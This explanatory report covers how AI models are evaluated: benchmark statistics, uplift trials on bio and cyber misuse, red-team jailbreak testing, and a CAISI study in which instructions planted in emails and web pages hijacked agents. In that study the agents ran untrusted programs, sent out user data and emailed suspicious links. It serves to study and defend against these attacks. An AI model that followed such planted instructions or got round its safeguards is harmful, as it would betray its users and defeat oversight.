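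Holding back questions for the final run also widens the margin of error. If Larkspur tunes its setup on 75 of its 100 questions and runs the other 25 once, the margin around a score of 80% doubles to about 16 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

None of these margins accounts for leaked questions, a bad answer key or a weak setup. They also depend on the questions being a fair sample of their kind. Benchmark writers rarely pick questions at random from a well-defined collection, so the margin for generalised accuracy is often too narrow.

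### The mixed model and the 22-model study

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, which estimates the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the formula is:

logit(*p<sub>ij</sub>*) = *θ<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, with *b<sub>i</sub>* ~ N(0, *σ*²)

Here *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and it turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. The model's ability is *θ<sub>j</sub>*, and the question's easiness is *b<sub>i</sub>*. The last part of the formula is the assumption that easiness follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *σ*. The method is "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed quantity and each question's easiness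 as a random draw.

A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, because 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Its chance rises to 97% on a question two units easier and falls to 35% on one two units harder. The tester averages the chances across the whole bell curve to get generalised accuracy. If *σ* is 2, the average is about 70%, lower than 80%, because the chance falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

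Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They compared it with a simple average and with a method that uses repeated runs but no GLMM. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows that on GPQA-Diamond every method gave much the same scores but different margins. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave margins that were wider than necessary. For generalised accuracy, its margins were valid but wide. Repeated runs narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

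Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If one model beats another on GPQA-Diamond, a buyer may therefore have little reason to expect it to do better on other science questions.

The GLMM also shows that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or people and AI models may find different things hard. If the second explanation is right, human intuition is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail.

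Models can get the same average score on two tasks but answer one less consistently. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent from run to run. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more.

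Generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) are common in other fields, but NIST finds that AI evaluators seldom use them. One exception is *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes a separate term for each prompt because the models received the same prompts repeatedly. Another is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers and gives each paper its own term. In that study, one difference was barely significant in a simpler analysis (*p* = 0.046) but highly significant in the GLMM (*p* < 0.001). Both analyses used the same data, so accepting the stronger result means accepting the GLMM's assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

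### Reporting the result

NIST advises testers to share the details of a test, including results for individual questions, and to limit their claims to what the test can support. For example, if a model solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks, testers should report that score with its margin of error (give or take 6 tasks), the tools the model had and its limit of forty commands, rather than conclude that "the model cannot hack."

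According to the draft, releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, is an emerging practice. Transcripts let outsiders look for cheating and scoring errors. They can also reveal the solutions to anyone training a new model, so testers who want to reuse a benchmark have a reason to withhold them.

Even a careful claim about a benchmark may give the public little information about danger. NIST lists as an open question for researchers how well tests before release predict a model's risks and effects afterwards.

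### Tools that governments supply

UK AISI offers Inspect, a free, open-source framework for running tests, so testers don't have to write all the software themselves. The tester supplies the tasks, the model, any tools the model may use and a scoring method. Inspect runs the test and produces scores with a full log of each attempt. It also comes with many public benchmarks.

The American centre uses Inspect too, and built its search for cheating on it. There were far too many transcripts for people to read them all, so staff used AI reviewers. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, staff gave the reviewers a transcript, a list of known tricks for that benchmark, and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

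Singapore's equivalent is Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation. A user connects a model or a finished application, chooses from a library of benchmarks and gets a report of the scores. Moonshot also supports red-teaming.

NIST released its testing tool Dioptra in 2024 under President Biden's order. The user puts in a model and chooses an attack, such as tampering with the model's data, and Dioptra measures how far the model's performance falls. Pillsbury's *AI Testing* recommends this kind of testing to customers who want to check a supplier's claims. Such testing would help Larkspur find out whether someone could sabotage its chatbot, but not whether the chatbot could give instructions for making a nerve agent.

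NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to address the problem of leaked questions. It grades models on data that their developers have not seen, as Kelley reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Participants volunteer to contribute data or submit models of any kind that works with the programme's interface. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST planned to start that summer with a few outside models and tasks and to expand in four phases, and it warned against reading too much into the early results.

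Testing a model on questions it hasn't seen is the best defence against memorised answers, but the questions don't stay secret for long. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives them as soon as the test begins, so NIST will need a steady supply of new ones.

DualChem, a benchmark published on 28 October 2026, is a set of questions that government agencies can put to an AI model to get a score. Scale AI produced it through a partnership with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

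### Objections to AI 800-2

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, but some commenters published their own. The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but objected that NIST pays too little attention to reliability. An AI agent that completes a task 70% of the time is able to do it but is not reliable enough to depend on.

The researchers tested 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each task five times, for more than 500 benchmark runs in total, and also varied the wording of instructions and introduced technical faults. Agents often coped with a real fault, such as a service that failed to respond, but had trouble with a harmless change in wording. Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Princeton University describes these findings as preliminary because they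 rest on a limited set of benchmarks.

The draft discusses repeated runs mainly as a way to get more certainty at a higher cost, but the researchers want NIST to make them a basic requirement. Two agents can both score 70% on 100 tasks, one by failing the same 30 every time and the other by failing a different 30 on each run. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do that with the second.

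This is a good objection, and AI 800-3 already has some of the statistics needed to answer it, because a GLMM separates variation between questions from variation between runs. But five runs are too few to show that an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of a perfect score over five runs, but only about a 5% chance of passing sixty in a row.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measures the size of this problem. Researchers used five runs of each task to predict two measures of success over sixty runs. A simple method, which treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points across three sets of tasks. A second method, which first estimates how success rates are spread across all the tasks, reduced the average error to between 1 and 7 points. The simple method did better on two of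 the three sets when the researchers predicted results for no more runs than they had observed.

How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on its use. A bank that lets one make payments needs it to work nearly every time, while a burglar can tolerate many failures.

Eighteen civil rights and other civil society groups complained instead that NIST had left out discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial in which the Alliance used the draft to test whether several models, acting as housing advisers, steered buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. The Alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. Even a technically perfect test will miss racial steering if nobody thinks of it at that point.

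The groups want NIST to tell testers in fields such as housing, lending and employment to look for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a model responds differently to the same request because of someone's race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when the results are worse for one group even if the model treats everyone's request alike. They also want NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields, because existing ones weren't designed to detect such harms.

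In the trial, the Alliance used another AI model to mark the answers, but found that staff had to read the raw data to catch invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic marking had missed. The Alliance also worried that the company behind the marking model might withdraw it, which would break the test.

NIST could reply that AI 800-2 covers method and doesn't prevent testers from measuring discrimination. But testers in a hurry will probably measure what the guidance mentions. The groups may struggle to persuade NIST, since the White House has told the agency to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and the agency's testing centre concentrates on national security.

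### The international guide

The network's guide draws heavily on NIST's work. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice, and NIST said afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft of AI 800-2. The members finished the guide in time for a meeting in Seoul the following July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Throughout the guide, they refer readers to AI 800-2 for details, though it was still a draft.

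The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, so it has no advice on building new ones. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, including AI 800-2, and does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies.

It is more useful on elicitation, with three groups of questions and advice to record every setting that testers tried and discarded. In its glossary, the network also describes preregistration as best practice. To preregister, testers write down their plan, and even a draft of the report, before they begin work on the model.

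NIST and the network differ most on the final step, analyzing and reporting results. NIST devotes the third part of AI 800-2 to it, while the network puts the interpretation of results out of scope and mentions confidence intervals only briefly, in its advice on debugging.

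## Trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm

A benchmark tests a model on its own, but governments mostly worry about what a person could do with the model. That person has to think of the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the instructions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at advising on laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. That result doesn't show whether a beginner with such a model would get further than a beginner with a search engine.

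An uplift trial tries to find out by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The method comes from medicine, and researchers are still working out how to apply it to AI. On 24 November 2026, NIST published the first public draft of its guidance on the subject, SP 2400-801. Much of the practical knowledge is in researchers' heads, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running them. ("RCT" stands for randomised controlled trial.)

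### How a trial works

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot company, wants to know whether its chatbot would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. It first has to decide whether it is worried about, for example, a lone untrained amateur or a well-funded team. The two would get different help from the same chatbot, so a trial with one is poor evidence about the other.

Larkspur can't recruit terrorists, so it recruits people with similar skills, such as students who have never worked in a laboratory. It randomly assigns each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the chatbot. If people could choose, the keenest might all pick the chatbot, and Larkspur would mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for uplift. The group without the chatbot gets the internet because a real attacker would have it.

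Both groups then attempt the same harmless task, which should need much the same skills as the harmful one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five qualities of a good task, starting with the most important:

- It is safe, even if a beginner makes a mistake.
- Very few people can do it without the model. If nearly everyone can, the model has no room to help.
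- It resembles what the imagined attacker would do, with equipment that the attacker could get.
- It has separate parts, so someone who fails the first can still try the second.
- Its results depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but the people grading their work shouldn't, because a grader who expects the chatbot to help may be generous with borderline results from participants who had one. Larkspur should also preregister its main measure of success, so that it can't make many comparisons and report only the one it prefers.

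### How many people a trial needs

Larkspur puts 50 people in each group. About 20% succeed without the chatbot and 35% with it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.35 × 0.65/50), or 8.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 15 ± 17 points, or −2 to 32. The chatbot may make no difference, or it may more than double a novice's chance of success.

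Researchers can avoid this by working out a trial's power in advance. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true uplift is 15 points, Larkspur's trial has a power of only about 40%, so it will probably miss it. Researchers often aim for 80%. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate without the model and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with it, each group needs roughly this many people:

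*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36 |
| 20% | 35% | 135 |
| 20% | 27.5% | about 500 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |

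Halving the uplift from 15 points to 7.5 almost quadruples the number of people a trial needs. The last row shows that a 15-point uplift is easier to detect when the starting rate is low, which is a statistical reason to choose a task that few people can do unaided. Many real trials are about as small as Larkspur's. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

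Small trials are a particular problem when the question is about safety, because an AI developer that tests too few people can't show that its model is dangerous and may treat that as a reason to release it. A drug company has the opposite incentive, since it can't sell a drug without testing enough patients to show that the drug works. Anyone deciding about a release should look at the top of the interval, 32 points in Larkspur's case, as well as at whether the interval includes zero.

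### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest publicly reported trial in a real biology laboratory, which was privately run. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up.

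Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to find out for themselves which materials to use. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet.

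An independent statistician assigned people to groups using the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the assignment. Two couriers collected samples from both groups under code names and mixed them together before grading.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant.

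The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of people to complete the tasks without a model and 40% with one. The tasks were so hard that far fewer succeeded, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group got that far. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned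 from the start. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these models and users.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found much larger effects when 57 novices answered biology questions and did biology tasks on computers. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Hong's participants used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

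UK AISI found a similar effect on planning. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is only part of the work, though. In the Boston trial, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

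Transformer also reports that, in UK AISI's internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model. That would be weak evidence of uplift if the studies had no comparison group, because more than half of Hong's internet group grew cells without a model.

### Government trials in New Mexico and Britain

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, ran a pilot with ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The three-day task involved getting harmless bacteria to make a protein. Three of the five people with the model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

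This is weak evidence, although the effect looks large. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and such studies will usually be too small. They would rather observe a few people closely and record where the model helps or fails. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Developers can use observations like this to see where safeguards would do the most good. But a government needs studies of larger groups to estimate how much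 more likely an attack has become.

UK AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to run a larger trial, this one on hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish between September 2025 and January 2026, and described the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Some participants were novices, while others had technical skills but were not expert hackers. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

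Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of how much AI helped people complete an attack were generally not statistically significant. Even if all 157 participants had been novices, the margin of error on the 18-point difference could have been as much as 16 points. Only some were novices, so the actual margin could have been larger.

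AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. If they are right, AI may do more to increase the number of people who try hacking than to improve any one attack.

The models refused requests from half of the participants who used AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. A criminal using a model without safeguards might get more help than these participants did.

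### When the task is not the real one

All these trials use stand-in tasks, which can be easier or harder than the real ones. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the test environment isn't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift". Hong's participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately rather than as one project.

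A trial can also cover only one or two of the many ways to do harm, and a model that doesn't help with one method may still help with another. The researchers Paskov interviewed suggest that organisations share libraries of tasks, so that no single team has to pay for them all. They also suggest asking experts, before a trial starts, how well its task represents the real one and what each possible result would mean. This would make it harder for anyone to dismiss the task afterwards because they dislike the result.

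Secrecy makes such judgements harder still. One interviewee complained that developers' published summaries often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of published trials, one of which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether a figure like this means a rise from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 76%. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

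The same paper describes a much larger trial, with 527 teams in three groups and 67 experts who graded the work blind. The uplift was below the researchers' threshold for concern overall but slightly above it for radiological threats. Biological threats raised the least concern. A threshold makes clear how much uplift the researchers consider too much, though someone still has to justify where they set it.

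### When participants use the model badly

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often did better than novices who had their help, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of them. In Hong's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, although everyone had received four hours of training in using AI.

Researchers can train participants for longer, recruit people who already use AI well, or measure each person's skill and take it into account. A trial with ordinary users fairly tests what they can do today. But a developer releasing a model that people will use for years needs to know what those people could do after more practice, which a trial with beginners will probably underestimate. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

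Skill may matter less than this suggests, at least for manual work. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Members of the comparison group can also undermine a trial by secretly using AI. Researchers can keep the two groups apart, lend the comparison group laptops that block AI sites, and offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to using AI. Four of the 76 people in Hong's internet group admitted to using it occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

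It is also becoming less clear which tools the comparison group should have. Hong's team had to block the AI summaries in search engines to create an internet without AI, which few people use any more. Comparing each new model with the AI that is already freely available gives a better measure of what the new model adds. But each model might add only a little while the total danger grows a great deal. One of Paskov's interviewees compared this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

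### When the model changes or goes out of date

Developers often update a model without changing its name or telling anyone. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still planning its trial. If this happens during a trial, early and late participants are effectively using different products. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers until the trial ends.

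Newer models can still appear while a trial is running. Hong's team gave the model group access to GPT-5 partway through the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. They published their results six months later. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than the 30 days in which the US government can examine a new model before release.

Repeating a trial for every model would be expensive because researchers have to recruit new people each time. Companies often release products in stages, and one of Paskov's interviewees suggests using this to run trials. If some customers get a model a month before others for reasons unrelated to their skills, researchers can compare the two groups at little extra cost. This would work well for measuring how much a model helps programmers. It is much less suitable for measuring help with weapons, since some of the public would have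 the model before anyone knew the result.

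## How a red-team test is run and scored

In RAND's hacking trial, many of the people the models refused simply asked again. A determined criminal would try much harder. When a red team tests a model's safeguards, its members act as that criminal and look for a jailbreak, a way to get help that the developer meant to block.

Red-teamers adapt to each failure, so a skilled team and an unskilled one can get very different results from the same model. A report that testers "broke" a model, or failed to, means little unless it also describes the conditions they worked under.

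Suppose Larkspur lends its chatbot to a government red team five weeks before launch.

### Choosing the harm and the attacker

The team first decides which harm to attempt, and this choice alone can greatly change the result. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI's testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. If Larkspur's red team tested only biology, the company could truthfully advertise that experts had needed five hours to defeat its safeguards, even though a fraudster might need only ten minutes.

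Developers have put a lot of work into blocking biological misuse, which may also be easier to block than hacking. The AI Security Institute points out that some kinds of misuse resemble few innocent requests, so developers can block them without annoying many customers. Hacking is harder to tell apart from legitimate work, because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult examples, the filters on a family of models released that July caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones.

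The team also has to describe the attacker. A teenager with a free afternoon will give up long before a criminal gang, which can also pay for many accounts.

Finally, the team decides what counts as success. One bad answer might be enough if the harm comes from a single piece of information. For more complicated harms, UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests to the same model. These are also OpenAI's biggest worry, because a serious cyberattack can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a separate trick for each of 50 steps, and each trick works 90% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 0.5% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can use the same trick throughout. The 0.5% figure overstates how well the safeguards work, though, because an attacker who fails at one step can usually try it again.

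### Agreeing the level of access

Testers can attack the product that customers will use, or the developer can show them more of how it works:

| Access | What testers get | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The product as a customer sees it | An outsider could do the same |
| Grey box | The product, plus some inside information about its safeguards | The safeguards have a weakness, which an outsider might take longer to find |
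| Safeguards removed | The model without its filters or trained refusals | The model has the dangerous ability |
| White box | The model's weights and internal workings | A thief, or anyone who downloads an open model, could do the same |

Under voluntary agreements, government testers often get more access than customers do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI grey-box access, which let testers read the exact wording of the company's policy and the reasoning of the AI model that checks for dangerous content. They also saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt, while a criminal would have to guess why an attempt failed.

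With this kind of help, Larkspur's red team would find more weaknesses in five weeks, which is what the company needs if it intends to fix them. But the time the team took would be a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

A team can also ask for several versions of a model. OpenAI says SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra without its biological safeguards and in two configurations with them. The group examined the model's abilities and its refusals.

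### Setting a budget of time and attempts

Suppose that one kind of attack works on Larkspur's chatbot 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Larkspur could say that its safeguards stop 98% of these attacks, but they would still probably fail at least once against someone who tried 50 times.

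If the team makes 300 attempts and they all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a run of 300 failures would happen about 5% of the time. An attacker facing a 1% rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts. According to the statistical rule of three, if all *n* attempts fail, the highest success rate that fits the results at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which is only practical if software makes the attempts.

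Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A 2% success rate might mean that 2 prompts in every 100 always work and the other 98 never do. An attacker who picks one prompt and repeats it 50 times would then still have only a 2% chance.

An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. If every failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt by a tenth of a percentage point, that chance grows from 2% to about 7% by the fiftieth attempt. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts then rises from 64% to 90%. After the first success, the attacker can reuse whatever worked. Larkspur can make attacks harder by closing the accounts of people who keep sending suspicious requests, but a test without account closures won't measure their effect.

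The rule of three has the same limitation. If the team tried 300 variations on one idea and all of them failed, the result is very little evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a different idea.

Developers increasingly use software to try more attacks than people could. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the models for over a month, using both human and automated methods.

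### Grading the answers

The team needs marking rules that separate answers that give real help from those that merely sound alarming. People or another AI model apply these rules to every answer. Even a grader that wrongly marks only 1% of harmless answers as harmful will produce, on average, three false successes in 300 failed attempts, so somebody has to check the apparent successes by hand. OpenAI expects its jailbreak scores to vary more when the simulated attacker has a large budget, partly because both the grader and the model then have to handle every scenario.

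A jailbroken model can also give bad answers. UK AISI warns that its measure of how often a model complies doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Testers can check for this by comparing the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, on a set of cybersecurity tasks with nothing blocking it. The model solved 83.6% of them without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from the automated search, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

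Testers may agree that a jailbreak worked but disagree about how much it matters. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive three days after Claude Fable 5 was released. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also tested less capable models, which helps show how much risk the jailbreak added.

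Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide and published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would also help governments, because the word "jailbreak" now covers both trivial and serious lapses. But a developer that writes the scale has a stake in which jailbreaks count as serious.

### Reporting, fixing and retesting

The red team gives Larkspur a full record of its successful attempts so that the company can reproduce them. The team publishes much less, because the details of a working jailbreak would help criminals. Larkspur then changes its safeguards, and the team attacks again.

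UK AISI and OpenAI went through several such rounds with GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

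A proper retest has to include both the old attack and a fresh attempt to get around the fix. When OpenAI first tried the best jailbreak from its automated search against working safeguards, the attacker could complete 10% of the cybersecurity tasks. After the company added more protection, the figure was 0%. This shows only that OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about. If Larkspur blocks the exact wording that the red team used, it can also report 0%, even if a different approach would still work.

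Keeping the old attacks is still worthwhile, because a later model may fail against attacks that an earlier one resisted. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover the models' own refusals, not the filters around both models. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the attacks and could work on the model until it did well against them.

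### Guidance from Japan, Singapore and ISO

Japan's AI Safety Institute sets out much the same sequence in its 2024 guide to red-teaming, from planning through attack to reporting and improvements. Testers first write down what could go wrong with the system, then work out how an attacker might cause it. Because the guide is for companies that build or offer products based on language models, it covers the whole product, including the databases and other software connected to the model. Larkspur's staff might use it to check whether the chatbot could leak customer records, a test that a government team checking whether a model helps with weapons would probably never run.

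Singapore has concentrated on language and culture. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in AI models, in English and in their own languages. Cultural bias is harder to grade, because someone from Bangkok may recognise an insulting stereotype that a grader in London would miss. Singapore's institute has also led joint tests with the international network of government institutes to see whether safeguards work in languages other than English. A later joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

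The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has a red-teaming project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, within a series of standards on testing AI. Agreed terms and a minimum list of what to record would make tests from different countries easier to compare. The committee will find it much harder to agree on how many hours testers should spend attacking a model. For now, there is less international agreement on red-teaming than on benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left red-teaming out of its 2026 guide, even though software can do some of the work, such as checking whether a model refuses a fixed list of requests.

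### The agent-hijacking study

In the tests described so far, the attacker is the person using the model. An outsider can also attack an AI agent that reads emails and web pages by planting instructions in them to misdirect it. If the agent follows those instructions, the outsider has hijacked it, and the user may not notice. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, describes experiments on such attacks.

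The staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate job to do for its user and comes across data containing instructions for a harmful task. If it completes the harmful task, the test counts it as hijacked. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

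The staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding harmful tasks. The new tasks had the agent run a program from an untrusted source, send out the user's data in bulk, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently did what the attacker wanted.

The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace jobs, and measured the results on other jobs they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker could succeed without knowing much about the system.

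Judging by the first figure alone, the agent appeared to resist about nine attacks in ten. The higher figure came from the same model, after people studied its particular weaknesses as a serious attacker would. These were simulations with one model, so neither figure is an estimate of how often criminals hijack agents in practice.

The staff also looked separately at five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but that figure doesn't show how the tasks differed in success rate and potential damage. Getting the agent to run a malicious program worked often and could open the way to many other attacks. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

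When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost exactly 100%, because 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion times. The chance of success must therefore have differed a great deal between scenarios. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, an attack would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time, so the scenarios where every attempt failed probably mostly had chances well below 10%.

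Developing a new attack seems to have helped far more than repeating one, with a gain of 70 percentage points compared with 23. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so these gains are only roughly comparable.

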